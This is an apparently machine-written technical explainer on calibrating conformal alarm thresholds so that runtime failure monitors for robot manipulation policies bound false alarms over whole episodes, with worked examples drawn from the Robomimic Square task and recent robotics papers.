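# Conformal alarm thresholds for monitoring whole robot episodes

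## What does it mean to control false alarms over a whole robot episode?

Learned policies now control many robots by turning camera images and joint readings into movements. Engineers train these policies on recorded demonstrations instead of programming them by hand. The policies sometimes fail, often in ways nobody anticipated. A runtime monitor computes a failure score while the robot works and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, so that the robot can stop or a person can step in. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more attempts that would have succeeded. Engineers can set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any model's scores into limits with a stated error rate. The method needs a modest number of successful attempts, but no examples of failure and no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution.

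### The policy, the episode and the alarm rule

The running example is the Square task from Robomimic, a public benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. A robot arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a peg. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that succeeded in 90% of 1,000 test attempts, with an average completion time of 151 control steps and a standard deviation of 20. In the failed attempts, the nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up tilted on the peg, or never left the table. An episode, also called a rollout, is one attempt, from the start to success, failure or timeout.

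The policy takes in the latest observation, generates a sequence of future actions, and executes the first few before planning again. The monitor computes a score only when the policy plans. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) used policies that execute four or eight actions before planning again. A Square episode of average length would yield 38 scores with four actions per plan and 19 with eight. Below, "timestep" means a moment when the monitor computes a score.

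The failure score s_t is higher when the episode looks more like a failure at timestep t. The most consistent score in Xu and colleagues' tests comes from a network that maps the robot's observations to random noise. Observations like those in successful demonstrations land where such noise is likely, and unfamiliar ones land further out. The score is the squared distance from the origin. On the Square task, it jumped when the gripper lost the nut. Römer and colleagues add a measure of how scattered the policy's proposed actions are. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) estimates task progress from the policy's internal activations and scores how far it lags behind the pace of a typical success. The calibration below works with any of these scores. A bad score will miss failures, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

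The alarm rule compares s_t with a threshold γ_t, which may stay constant or change with time, and raises an alarm at the first timestep where s_t > γ_t. Write T for that timestep, with T infinite if no alarm ever comes, and H for the longest permitted episode. The episode-level false-alarm rate is then

P(T ≤ H | the episode succeeds).

Bhardwaj and colleagues define a monitor's false-positive rate this way, and Römer and colleagues express the same event as the score exceeding its threshold in at least one timestep. If the score stays low for 18 timesteps of a successful nut placement and exceeds the threshold at the nineteenth, the episode counts as a false alarm. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the same count for surgical robots, where the first alarm already interrupts the procedure.

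The per-timestep rate, by contrast, is the share of successful episodes whose score is above the threshold at a given timestep. (Adaptive conformal inference targets another quantity, the long-run share of errors in a stream of predictions.) The same monitor can have quite different results for single timesteps and whole episodes. In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often their score ranks a random failure above a random success. The figure was 0.909 when they compared episodes by their highest scores and 0.788 when they compared individual moments. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, but the gap shows that results for moments and episodes can't be substituted for each other.

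### How false alarms multiply over timesteps

Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at each timestep so that 5% of successful episodes exceed it there. If the scores at different timesteps were independent, a successful episode of m timesteps would have no alarms with probability 0.95^m, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^m. That chance is 64% over 20 timesteps, which is roughly the length of a Square episode with a new plan every eight control steps, and 99.4% over 100 timesteps.

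Real scores are not independent, because camera images a fraction of a second apart look much the same. This changes the false alarm rate over whole episodes, and the per-timestep rate alone is not enough to work out by how much. Suppose there are 20 successful episodes of 20 timesteps each, and at each timestep exactly one episode scores above the threshold, so the per-timestep rate is 5%. If it is the same episode each time, one episode in 20 raises an alarm, which is 5%. If it is a different episode each time, all 20 do, which is 100%.

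The episode-level rate lies between the largest per-timestep rate and the sum of the per-timestep rates, capped at 100%. This upper limit is called the union bound. With ten timesteps at 5% each, the episode-level rate can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and it would be 40% if the timesteps were independent. Most monitors probably have a lower rate than independence would give, because their scores change smoothly and the threshold crossings therefore cluster in the same few episodes. Measuring how much lower requires data from whole episodes.

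Römer and colleagues tested a monitor that raises an alarm when two scores exceed their thresholds at once. They compared thresholds set separately at each timestep with two kinds of threshold calibrated on whole episodes. On average, over five tasks and ten target rates from 1% to 10%, the per-timestep thresholds flagged 35% of the successful test episodes. Of the two kinds calibrated on whole episodes, a time-varying band flagged 16% and a constant threshold flagged 13%.

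This comparison does not isolate the multiplication effect. Most of the test episodes had altered objects or starting positions, and those changes alone can raise the scores. The paper also describes its per-timestep threshold once as a quantile of the calibration scores and once as their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Still, all three kinds of threshold were tested on the same episodes, and the per-timestep kind interrupted more than twice as many successful episodes as either of the others. Römer and colleagues exclude the per-timestep threshold from their guarantee.

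### Split conformal prediction for a single number

We first ignore the timesteps and assume that each episode yields one number, Z. The user has a calibration set of n successful episodes, with values Z₁ to Zₙ, and wants a limit that the value from the next successful episode will exceed with probability at most α. The significance level α is the false-alarm rate the user will accept.

Conformal prediction is often used for broader questions, such as which labels are plausible for an image, but a monitor needs only an upper limit on one number. Split conformal prediction uses one dataset to shape the score and another to set the limit. Papadopoulos and colleagues first described it in 2002, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

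The method assumes that the numbers are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, so the numbers may depend on each other as long as the dependence is symmetric. A trend violates this assumption. If the gripper wears out and the scores rise from one episode to the next, the latest episode is more likely than the first to have the largest number.

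We can rank the n calibration numbers and the new one together, assuming for simplicity that no two are equal. Given exchangeability, every order is equally likely, so the new number has probability 1/(n+1) of taking any particular rank. The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n+1).

For k up to n, the new number is among the k smallest in the full list exactly when it does not exceed the k-th smallest calibration number, and the user can compute that value before the new episode begins. It remains to choose the smallest k for which k/(n+1) reaches 1 − α:

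k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The k-th smallest calibration value is the conformal quantile. If k comes out as n + 1, no calibration value is high enough, and the threshold has to be infinite: the monitor never raises an alarm. Ties can only make it more likely that the new number stays within the limit.

The rounding makes the limit only slightly conservative. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that the probability of staying within the limit is at least 1 − α and, when there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

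This example uses invented values for ten successful Square episodes: 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.4, 3.8 and 4.5. The last column shows the result of using the ordinary (1−α)-quantile, which has n in place of n + 1 in the formula for k.

| α | k | Conformal threshold | Chance that a new success exceeds it | Ordinary quantile, and chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9 | 3.8 | 2/11, about 18% | 3.4, about 27% |
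| 0.10 | 10 | 4.5 | 1/11, about 9% | 3.8, about 18% |
| 0.05 | 11 | infinite | 0% | 4.5, about 9% |

The ordinary quantile is too low because it leaves the new episode out of the count. The failure detector *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses this uncorrected quantile, so it treats its level as approximate. The false-alarm rate can exceed α, but always by less than 1/(n+1). This excess is up to nine percentage points with ten calibration episodes, but under 0.16 points with the 629 that Xu and colleagues used to set the width of their threshold on the Square task.

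A small calibration set also limits how strict α can be. At α = 0.05, a finite threshold needs at least 19 successful episodes. The surgical study used exactly 19 for each task, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 values, and a new successful episode exceeds it with probability 1/20. Römer and colleagues had ten episodes for each of their two real-robot tasks. That is enough for a constant threshold at α = 0.10, but not at the nine stricter levels in their average, where the theorem does not cover any finite threshold.

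### The exchangeable unit is the episode

Fifty successful episodes with 19 scores each supply 50 calibration points rather than 950, because timesteps are not exchangeable. Scores within one episode resemble each other, and they change systematically as the task proceeds; Römer and colleagues observe that theirs are often smallest at the start. If the timesteps of a nut placement were shuffled, the release could come before the grasp, and the result would be easy to tell from a real episode. Even if the 950 scores were exchangeable, the false-alarm limit would hold for one new score, not for all the scores in a new episode.

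Episodes are more plausibly exchangeable. If the same policy performs the same task from starting positions drawn in the same way, the order of the episodes carries no information, however strongly the scores within each episode depend on each other. So each episode should contribute one number to the calibration that reflects the whole episode. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest score in each episode and applies ordinary split conformal prediction to those values. A score that accumulates over the episode, as in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), works similarly, because its final value is also its highest.

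Suppose instead that the user computes a conformal quantile separately at each timestep, from the n scores that the calibration episodes had there. Each of these limits is valid on its own, since the seventh scores of exchangeable episodes are themselves exchangeable. What the user gets is pointwise coverage: for any one given timestep t,

P(s_t ≤ γ_t) ≥ 1 − α.

Simultaneous coverage puts the whole episode inside the probability:

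P(s_t ≤ γ_t at every timestep t) ≥ 1 − α.

Simultaneous coverage implies pointwise coverage, but the converse fails, as the 64% above shows. A false alarm occurs when a successful episode's score leaves its limits at any point, so simultaneous coverage of at least 1 − α for successful episodes is equivalent to an episode-level false-alarm rate of at most α. A "95% band" in a paper can refer to either kind of coverage. Xu and colleagues mean the simultaneous kind. With α = 0.05, the score of a new successful episode stays below their time-varying threshold for the entire episode with probability at least 95%.

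### Which episodes the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to successful episodes, because the calibration set contains no others. If all episodes are drawn independently from one distribution, the successful ones also share a distribution, and the rank argument applies to them. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor will catch. Römer and colleagues point out that a guarantee on failures caught would require failure data, which their method does not use.

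α is also different from the share of alarms that are false. At a 90% success rate, about 900 of 1,000 Square episodes succeed, and a monitor that raises false alarms on exactly 5% of successful episodes would interrupt 45 of them. If it also caught 80 of the 100 failures, 45 of its 125 alarms, or 36%, would be false.

The new episode must also resemble the calibration episodes, and this condition can fail before the robot moves. In Römer and colleagues' monitor, a network learns from successful episodes what normal observations look like. Strictly, those episodes should be separate from the calibration set, because a network tends to give lower scores to its training data, which makes the threshold too low for new episodes. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this requirement but used the same episodes for training and calibration, and report that this worked well.

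Changes in the robot's surroundings are harder to rule out. Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 cm midway through Square episodes, and the average completion time rose from 151 to 195 control steps. In their simulated tasks, thresholds set on undisturbed episodes still worked well after the camera moved. When real robots handled a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, thresholds set on normal episodes sometimes led to alarms in nearly every successful episode. Xu and colleagues suspect that many of these successes were slow and jerky and could reasonably be called failures.

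A new task departs even further from the calibration conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) bounds the false-alarm rate over whole episodes under exchangeability, then applies its thresholds to tasks that were absent from calibration. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee depends on exchangeability, but argues that the thresholds should transfer because successful episodes had similar score curves on old and new tasks. That similarity is a reason to expect the thresholds to work on those tasks, but α is no longer guaranteed to bound the false-alarm rate there.

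## How does one threshold on the highest score cover every timestep?

When the threshold is constant, the monitor raises an alarm during an episode only if the episode's highest score exceeds it. The user can therefore calibrate the threshold on the highest scores alone. This max-score threshold is the simplest way to control the episode-level false-alarm rate, and it also works for scores that add up evidence, smooth it or combine two signals.

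### From the highest score to a guarantee

Let s_{i,t} be the score of calibration episode i at timestep t. From each episode the user keeps one number,

Z_i = max over t of s_{i,t},

and sets the constant threshold γ at the conformal quantile of Z₁ to Z_n.

Now take a new successful episode with highest score Z. If s_t > γ at some timestep, then Z > γ, because Z is at least as large as s_t. If Z > γ, then the score exceeds γ at the timestep where it peaks. So

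the monitor raises an alarm at some timestep ⇔ Z > γ.

The left side concerns a whole sequence of scores, but the right side concerns one number, and the rank argument for a single number applies to it. Taking the maximum is the same operation for every episode, so exchangeable episodes have exchangeable maxima. Without ties, the two-sided limit for a single number therefore carries over to the whole episode:

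1 − α ≤ P(no alarm during the episode) < 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

So the false-alarm rate is at most α, which Römer and colleagues prove in the same way for the constant version of their threshold.

The argument doesn't depend on the number of timesteps or on how their scores are related. Suppose that scores have the same distribution at all 19 timesteps of an episode. If the scores were independent, raising an alarm in 5% of episodes would require a threshold that only 0.27% of scores exceed at any one timestep. If all 19 scores in an episode were identical, the threshold could be one that 5% of scores exceed at each timestep. Real scores lie somewhere in between, and the user doesn't need to know where, because the highest scores from the calibration episodes already reflect the dependence between timesteps.

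### An example with 19 episodes

Suppose an engineer records 19 successful Square episodes, whose highest scores run from 2.0 to 4.6. At α = 0.05, k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the largest of these scores, 4.6. A new successful episode raises an alarm only if its highest score is the largest of all 20. Averaged over calibration sets, the probability of this is 1/20, which equals α.

Nineteen is a convenient number because 20 × 0.95 is whole. With other numbers, the rounding makes the monitor somewhat stricter about false alarms than the user asked, as this table for α = 0.05 shows:

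| Calibration episodes | Threshold | False-alarm rate without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | infinite | 0% |
| 19 | highest maximum | 5.0% |
| 20 | highest maximum | 4.8% |
| 38 | highest maximum | 2.6% |
| 39 | second-highest maximum | 5.0% |
| 50 | second-highest maximum | 3.9% |
| 99 | fifth-highest maximum | 5.0% |

An engineer with 38 episodes would benefit from recording one more. The threshold then drops from the highest episode maximum to the second highest, so the monitor can catch more failures and still stay within the 5% limit.

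Römer and colleagues call the max-score threshold simple but conservative. It must be conservative at particular timesteps, since its overall false-alarm rate is as close to α as rounding allows. If successful episodes usually peak while the gripper closes on the nut, those peaks determine γ for the entire episode. A score of 3.5 may be very unusual during the approach, when scores are normally low, but it raises no alarm because it is below the threshold of 4.6. A threshold that varies with time can address this.

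### Running maxima and accumulated scores

Some monitors track the running maximum, which is the highest score so far. The running maximum first exceeds a constant γ at the same timestep as the score itself, so using either one flags the same episodes at the same timesteps. The two differ only after the first alarm, when the score may fall back below γ while the running maximum stays above it, but by then the episode is already flagged.

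If the threshold falls over time, comparing the running maximum with it is no longer equivalent to comparing each score with it. Suppose the score reaches 3.0 early on, when the threshold is 3.5, and stays at 1.0 after that. If the threshold later drops to 2.8, the running maximum of 3.0 exceeds it, although no score exceeded the threshold at its own timestep. A user who monitors the running maximum against such a threshold also has to calibrate on running maxima.

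Adding up the scores changes the monitor much more. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), a score that adds up how much a policy's successive plans disagree. If a policy plans 16 actions and executes eight before planning again, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. A policy that works well should keep to roughly the same course, while a failing one may switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

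STAC samples a batch of plans each time and computes a statistical distance between the old and new batches over the period they share. It uses batches because these policies choose randomly among several reasonable courses of action, so comparing two single plans would be misleading. The score at timestep t is the sum of all the distances so far.

STAC's distances are never negative, so their running total never falls and an episode's highest score is its final total. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the (1−α)-quantile of the final totals from successful calibration episodes, and raise an alarm as soon as the running total exceeds it. They state that the probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful episode from the same distribution is then at most α.

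Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from 50 successful episodes for each simulated task and ten for the real one. Ten episodes are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%; the lowest rate they can guarantee with a finite threshold is about 9%. In the real task, where a mobile robot pushed a chair, STAC raised one false alarm in ten successful test episodes and caught eight of the ten failures. That many successes are also too few to distinguish a 5% false-alarm rate from a 10% one.

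Accumulation suits failures that develop gradually. Agia and colleagues give two reasons for it: the sum picks up disagreement that is slightly raised throughout the episode, and disagreement that occurs more often than usual. It is slow to react to one sudden large disagreement, however. Suppose successful episodes have a disagreement of about 0.5 at each of 19 timesteps, the threshold on the total is 10, and a threshold on single disagreements would be 1. Two invented failures show the difference:

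| Failure | Threshold of 1 on single disagreements | Threshold of 10 on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of 0.8 at every timestep | no alarm | alarm at timestep 13 |
| Disagreement of 3 at timestep 2, otherwise 0.5 | alarm at timestep 2 | alarm at timestep 16 |

In the second failure, the evidence appears at timestep 2, but the total must still rise past the totals that successful episodes normally reach. Alarms from accumulated scores therefore tend to come late. Römer and colleagues compared accumulation with sums over a short recent window, using a constant threshold for both. They found that accumulation could improve accuracy but detected failures much later, and they attribute much of accumulation's success to failed episodes lasting longer.

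A sum can also turn a small, harmless change into an alarm. Agia and colleagues applied the same accumulation and calibration to scores that measure how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. In their simulated task, two mobile robots closed a box. With boxes like those in training, these scores raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of successful episodes. With boxes of other sizes, they raised false alarms in every successful episode. STAC's false-alarm rates were 5% to 10% on familiar boxes and 3% to 15% on the others, depending on the distance measure. The unfamiliarity scores may have been much higher on the new boxes, but even a small excess at each timestep would eventually push the total over the threshold.

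### Smoothing over a recent window

A windowed score uses only the last few timesteps. Suppose a normal score is about 1, and successful episodes contain isolated spikes of 5, perhaps from a moment of glare in the camera image. A max-score threshold on the raw scores would be about 5 and would miss a failure in which the score rises to 3 and stays there. If the monitor averages the last five scores, a spike raises the average to only (5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.8. With the threshold at 1.8, the sustained rise to 3 triggers an alarm at its third timestep, when the average reaches 2.2.

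Smoothing allows a threshold that sustained failures can exceed. It doesn't lower the guaranteed false-alarm rate, because the max-score threshold already holds that rate at α for the raw scores. Römer and colleagues found that windows greatly reduced false alarms compared with single scores, but they used their per-timestep threshold, which has no episode-level guarantee.

The guarantee holds only if the user smooths the calibration and test episodes in the same way before taking each episode's maximum. If the engineer in the glare example calibrated on averages but monitored raw scores, each harmless spike would trigger an alarm. The smoothing can use only past and present scores, because the monitor has to compute it live. The user must also choose the window length before looking at the calibration scores. Trying 50 lengths on the calibration set and keeping the one with the lowest threshold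 would fit the window to those episodes, and new episodes would exceed the threshold more often.

At the start of an episode, the window is not yet full. Römer and colleagues sum the scores available so far, so the sums start low and only unusually high scores can trigger an early alarm. This makes failures in the first few timesteps harder to catch, but the guarantee still holds because the calibration episodes start the same way.

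*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer window to monitor a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. A technician steered the robot remotely, and the typical failure was a dropped cable. The monitor uses a world model, a network that predicts the robot's next camera images and joint readings from recent ones. The network learned only from successful episodes, and the uncertainty it outputs with each prediction is the failure score. The monitor smooths this score over 50 samples, giving the most recent samples the most weight, and calibration uses the highest smoothed score in each episode.

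Ward and colleagues repeatedly split their 14 held-out successes at random into seven for calibration and seven for testing, with α at 0.15. The formula gives k = ⌈8 × 0.85⌉ = 7, so the conformal threshold is the highest of the seven calibration maxima, and a new success should stay below it with probability 7/8, or 87.5%. On average over 32 splits, the monitor left 87.9% of the test successes uninterrupted and caught 95.1% of the nine failures.

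The agreement with 87.5% is weaker evidence than it appears because the standard deviation across splits was 17 percentage points, and one extra false alarm among seven test episodes changes the result by 14 points. Other scores in the same comparison did much worse. A measure of how smoothly the robot moved left only 64.7% of successful episodes uninterrupted, and random numbers left only 55.3%. Ward and colleagues suspect that the calibration half often differed from the test half because there were so few episodes.

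That explains the spread between splits better than the low averages. Random splitting makes the 14 episodes exchangeable, so with the conformal quantile and no ties, the average over all possible splits would be 87.5% for every score, even a useless one. An ordinary quantile, without the correction for the new episode, could lower that average to 75%. Both figures are well above 55.3%, although chance could considerably affect an average over 32 splits of the same 14 episodes. Ward and colleagues also average the thresholds from the different splits. The rank argument doesn't directly apply to this averaged threshold, because it isn't the k-th smallest value of any one calibration set.

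### Alarms that use two scores

FIPER, the two-score monitor of Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when both windowed scores exceed their thresholds at the same timestep. Every alarm therefore requires the score for unfamiliar observations to exceed its threshold, so the combined false-alarm rate can't be higher than that score's rate. If the observation threshold has level α, the combination does too, however the two scores depend on each other. Calibrating only one of the two thresholds would be enough for this bound.

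If an alarm sounds when either of two scores crosses its threshold, setting each threshold at 5% only guarantees an overall false alarm rate of at most 10%, by the union bound. To guarantee 5% overall, the user can set each threshold at 2.5% or split the 5% unequally. Stricter levels need more data. A finite threshold requires at least 39 calibration episodes at 2.5% and 99 at 1%.

Römer and colleagues tested both rules with constant thresholds, over the same target rates of 1% to 10%. Requiring both scores to cross their thresholds caught 59% of the failures and interrupted 13% of the successes. Raising an alarm when either score crossed its threshold caught 93% of the failures but interrupted 57% of the successes. They did not split α between the two thresholds for the either-score rule, but this explains only a small part of the increase in interrupted successes, because two unsplit thresholds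 would produce false alarms in at most 11% of successes on average if the conditions of the guarantee held. The altered test conditions probably explain much of the rest.

The rule that needs both scores often raises fewer false alarms than α allows. If the two scores were independent and each exceeded its threshold in 5% of successful episodes, both would do so in only 0.25% of them, and not necessarily at the same timestep. The user can recover the unused allowance by combining the scores before calibration. To do this, the user divides each score by a fixed scale, such as its typical value in a separate set of successful episodes, and takes the smaller result as u_t. Because u_t exceeds γ exactly when both scaled scores do, a max-score threshold on u_t has the usual two-sided limit. For an alarm on either score, u_t is the larger result, and the user doesn't need to split α. The scales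 determine how much each score matters, so the user has to fix them in advance. Römer and colleagues tried a related approach, a weighted combination of their normalised scores, but rejected it because it added a parameter to tune for each task and performed no better.

Agia and colleagues had a stronger reason to accept an alarm on either signal, because STAC misses failures in which the policy acts steadily but does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. Their full monitor, Sentinel, therefore also shows a video of the episode so far to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, and asks whether the robot is making progress. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC alone caught 44% of failures and Sentinel caught 93%.

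Combining the detectors increased false alarms in the box-closing task. On familiar boxes, STAC interrupted 6% of successful episodes, the vision-language model 11%, and Sentinel, which combines them, 14%. Sentinel's rate is below the sum of 17% because some false alarms fell in the same episodes. Splitting α wouldn't have brought Sentinel down to 5%, because the vision-language model has no threshold to calibrate, and its 11% would remain even if STAC never raised a false alarm. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that combining the detectors this way can increase false alarms.

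### One threshold for several tasks

Recent monitors for generalist policies, which follow written instructions and handle many tasks, still use the max-score threshold. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) make small random changes to a policy's weights and score how much the proposed actions differ as a result. They average the last five scores, take the highest average in each episode, and set the threshold at the conformal quantile with α = 0.05.

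Lee and Har chose a constant threshold because a change in the robot's surroundings can alter its speed. The tenth timestep of a test episode may then correspond to a different stage of the task than the tenth timestep in calibration. A constant threshold doesn't require the timesteps to line up, but Lee and Har say their guarantee still covers only successes under the calibration conditions. In their real-robot test, they calibrated on 20 successful attempts to put a green cup in a box and then switched to a black cup. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left uninterrupted, was 82.5%.

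The simulation experiments pooled five successful episodes from each of ten tasks, for a total of 50, and set the threshold at the second-highest maximum. Pooling yields enough data for a strict α, but the resulting false-alarm rate is an average over tasks. If one task involves a difficult grasp and all its maxima are higher than those of the other nine tasks, the threshold is the second highest of that task's five values. A new success at the difficult task then exceeds the threshold with probability 2/6, or 33%, while the other tasks have almost no false alarms. If all ten tasks are equally common, the overall rate is only about 3.3%.

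A separate threshold for each task would avoid this imbalance but needs enough episodes of every task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* uses 20 successful episodes per task in simulation and ten on the real robot. At α = 0.05, only the simulated tasks would have enough episodes for separate thresholds. The paper's failure score measures how much two separately trained copies of the policy disagree. In tests that included many altered scenes, the monitor interrupted an average of 19% of successful episodes, compared with 42% and 46% for two scores based on unfamiliar observations.

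## How is a threshold that changes over the episode calibrated?

A max-score threshold must be above the highest peaks of successful episodes, even at timesteps where their scores are always low. A functional conformal band instead rises and falls with the normal scores of successful episodes. The user works out the shape of the threshold from some of the successful episodes, then uses the others to set its height. The second step reduces each episode to one number, so the rank argument applies again. The construction is simplest when all episodes have the same number of timesteps, so we assume that for now.

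### From prediction sets for curves to alarm thresholds

Statisticians call data functional when each observation is a whole curve, such as a child's growth record. In *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data* (2015), Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman used conformal prediction to construct a region that would contain an entire new curve with a chosen probability, whatever the distribution of the curves. Ordinary conformal prediction repeats its calculation for every candidate value of the new observation, which is very slow when the candidates are curves, so they used the split version. To build bands, they first reduced each curve to a few coefficients.

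Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini avoid that reduction in *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021). They measure how unusual a curve is by its largest distance from a central curve, relative to a width that can vary over time. The curves within a given distance then fill a band, with one lower and one upper limit at each moment. A robot monitor can therefore compare each score with its limit as the score arrives. With a prediction set of another shape, the monitor might need the complete curve to tell whether it belonged to the set.

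Robot monitors use only the upper limit, because an unusually low failure score is no reason to stop the robot.

### Building the band

The user starts with successful episodes that played no part in training the failure score.

1. Split the episodes at random into two sets, A and B, and write n_B for the number of episodes in B.
2. At each timestep, average the scores of the episodes in A to get the mean curve μ_t. Also from A, choose a positive number σ_t for each timestep. This is the modulation function, which sets how wide the band is at one timestep relative to another.
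3. For each episode j in B, compute the largest scaled deviation above the mean: D_j = max over t of (s_{j,t} − μ_t)/σ_t.
4. Set h to the conformal quantile of these n_B deviations.
5. During a new episode, raise an alarm at the first timestep where s_t > μ_t + hσ_t.

If μ_t = 0 and σ_t = 1 at every timestep, these steps produce the max-score threshold, calibrated on B. The band is therefore a max-score threshold for a rescaled score. Only the relative sizes of the σ_t matter, because doubling all of them halves every D_j and so halves h, and the thresholds don't change.

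In this invented example, the Square task has four stages of one timestep each. Scores are normally low except when the arm places the nut on the peg.

| | Approach | Lift | Placing | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean μ_t | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Modulation σ_t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Scores of one episode in B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 8 | 2.1 |
| Its scaled deviations | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Threshold with h = 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
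| Scores of a failed episode | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 |

The episode from B contributes its largest scaled deviation, 1.5, to the calibration. Suppose the conformal quantile over all of B is 2. In the failed episode, the nut slips during the lift and the score reaches 5, which is above the threshold of 3 for this stage, so the monitor raises an alarm. A constant threshold of 9 would miss the failure, because the score never goes above 6.

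These numbers favor the band because its thresholds never exceed the constant one. If the band causes some false alarms during the lift and the release, it has to cause fewer during placing than the constant threshold does to keep the same overall rate. A constant threshold calibrated on the same successes might therefore be 8.5 rather than 9. It would then detect a failure that scores 8.8 during placing, which the band would miss. Whether the band detects more failures overall depends on when failures raise the score.

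### Why the guarantee covers the whole episode

The proof treats A as given. Once the user has chosen A, the mean curve and the modulation function no longer change. Let D be the largest scaled deviation of a new successful episode. Since every σ_t is positive,

s_t > μ_t + hσ_t at some timestep ⇔ (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t > h at some timestep ⇔ D > h.

The episodes in B and the new episode remain exchangeable when A is held fixed, because swapping any of them leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The same calculation turns each of these episodes into one number, so the numbers are exchangeable too. By the rank argument, D is at most h with probability at least 1 − α, and therefore

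P(s_t ≤ μ_t + hσ_t at every timestep) ≥ 1 − α.

This is called simultaneous coverage. If there are no ties, the probability is also below 1 − α + 1/(n_B+1). Both bounds hold for every possible A, so they also hold on average over random splits.

The false-alarm rate is at most α even if μ_t is inaccurate, but a poorly shaped threshold makes the monitor miss more failures. If A contains only five episodes, for example, the mean curve may be ragged and some thresholds far too high. Extra episodes are therefore often more useful in B, where they allow a smaller α and reduce the effect of rounding. For the Square task, Xu and colleagues used 269 successful episodes for the mean curve and 629 for the band's width. With a slower policy, they used 31 and 82.

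Splitting is expensive when episodes are scarce. At α = 0.05, a constant threshold needs 19 episodes, while the band needs 19 in B and at least a few more in A. Ten episodes, split evenly, give a finite conformal quantile only if α is at least 1/6, or about 17%. (Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues both write h as an ordinary quantile, which is always finite but lacks the correction for the new episode.)

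### Why A and B must not overlap

The mean curve is computed from the episodes in A, so a new episode tends to lie further from it than they do. For example, if eleven scores are independent and have the same distribution, the deviation of the eleventh from the mean of the first ten has a standard deviation about 11% larger than the deviations of those ten. Calibrating on those ten would make the threshold too low.

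Reusing episodes can do much more damage through the modulation function. Suppose an engineer uses the same 19 episodes for both steps, with α = 0.05, and sets σ_t to the largest amount by which any of them exceeds the mean at timestep t. The largest scaled deviation at every timestep is then exactly 1. Since h is the largest of the 19 deviations, it also equals 1, and the threshold at each timestep is the highest of the 19 scores there.

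With 20 independent timesteps, the false-alarm rate is again 64%, although the engineer asked for 5%. Calibrating on a separate set B would have revealed the problem, because many episodes in B would also have exceeded those limits and h would have come out well above 1.

Full conformal prediction avoids the split by including the new episode in the mean and the modulation function, so that every episode has the same influence. This requires having the new episode's complete score curve or trying every possible curve, so it doesn't suit a monitor that has to raise alarms while the robot is still moving.

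### A one-sided threshold from a two-sided band

Römer and colleagues prove their guarantee for the upper limit by starting with a band that has both limits. They measure each episode in B by its largest absolute deviation,

R_j = max over t of |s_{j,t} − μ_t|/σ_t,

and take h from these values. With probability at least 1 − α, a new successful episode then stays between μ_t − hσ_t and μ_t + hσ_t throughout. Every episode that stays between the two limits also stays below the upper one. The upper limit alone therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most α.

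This argument is correct, but it counts episodes with unusually low scores toward α, even though they never cause an alarm. If successful episodes are equally likely to leave the band at the top and at the bottom, the actual false-alarm rate for α = 0.05 is between 2.5% and 5%. In the Square example, a successful episode whose score drops to 0.5 during the lift has an absolute scaled deviation of 3. If that episode determined h, its low score would raise the thresholds from (2, 3, 9, 3) to (2.5, 3.5, 11, 3.5). The signed deviation D_j avoids this because low scores don't increase it.

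### Choosing the modulation function

The modulation function σ_t can be any positive function of time, as long as the user computes it from A alone or fixes it in advance. Xu and colleagues used two kinds. One is constant, with σ_t = 1/T, where T is the number of timesteps. Only the relative sizes of σ_t across timesteps matter, so 1/T has the same effect as 1, and the threshold is the mean curve raised by a fixed amount.

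Constant modulation accounts for changes in the typical score but not for changes in the spread of scores. In the Square example, suppose that successful episodes score up to 4 points above the mean during placing, and that this sets the fixed amount. The thresholds are then (5, 6, 9, 6), and the slipping nut, which scores 5 during the lift, no longer triggers an alarm.

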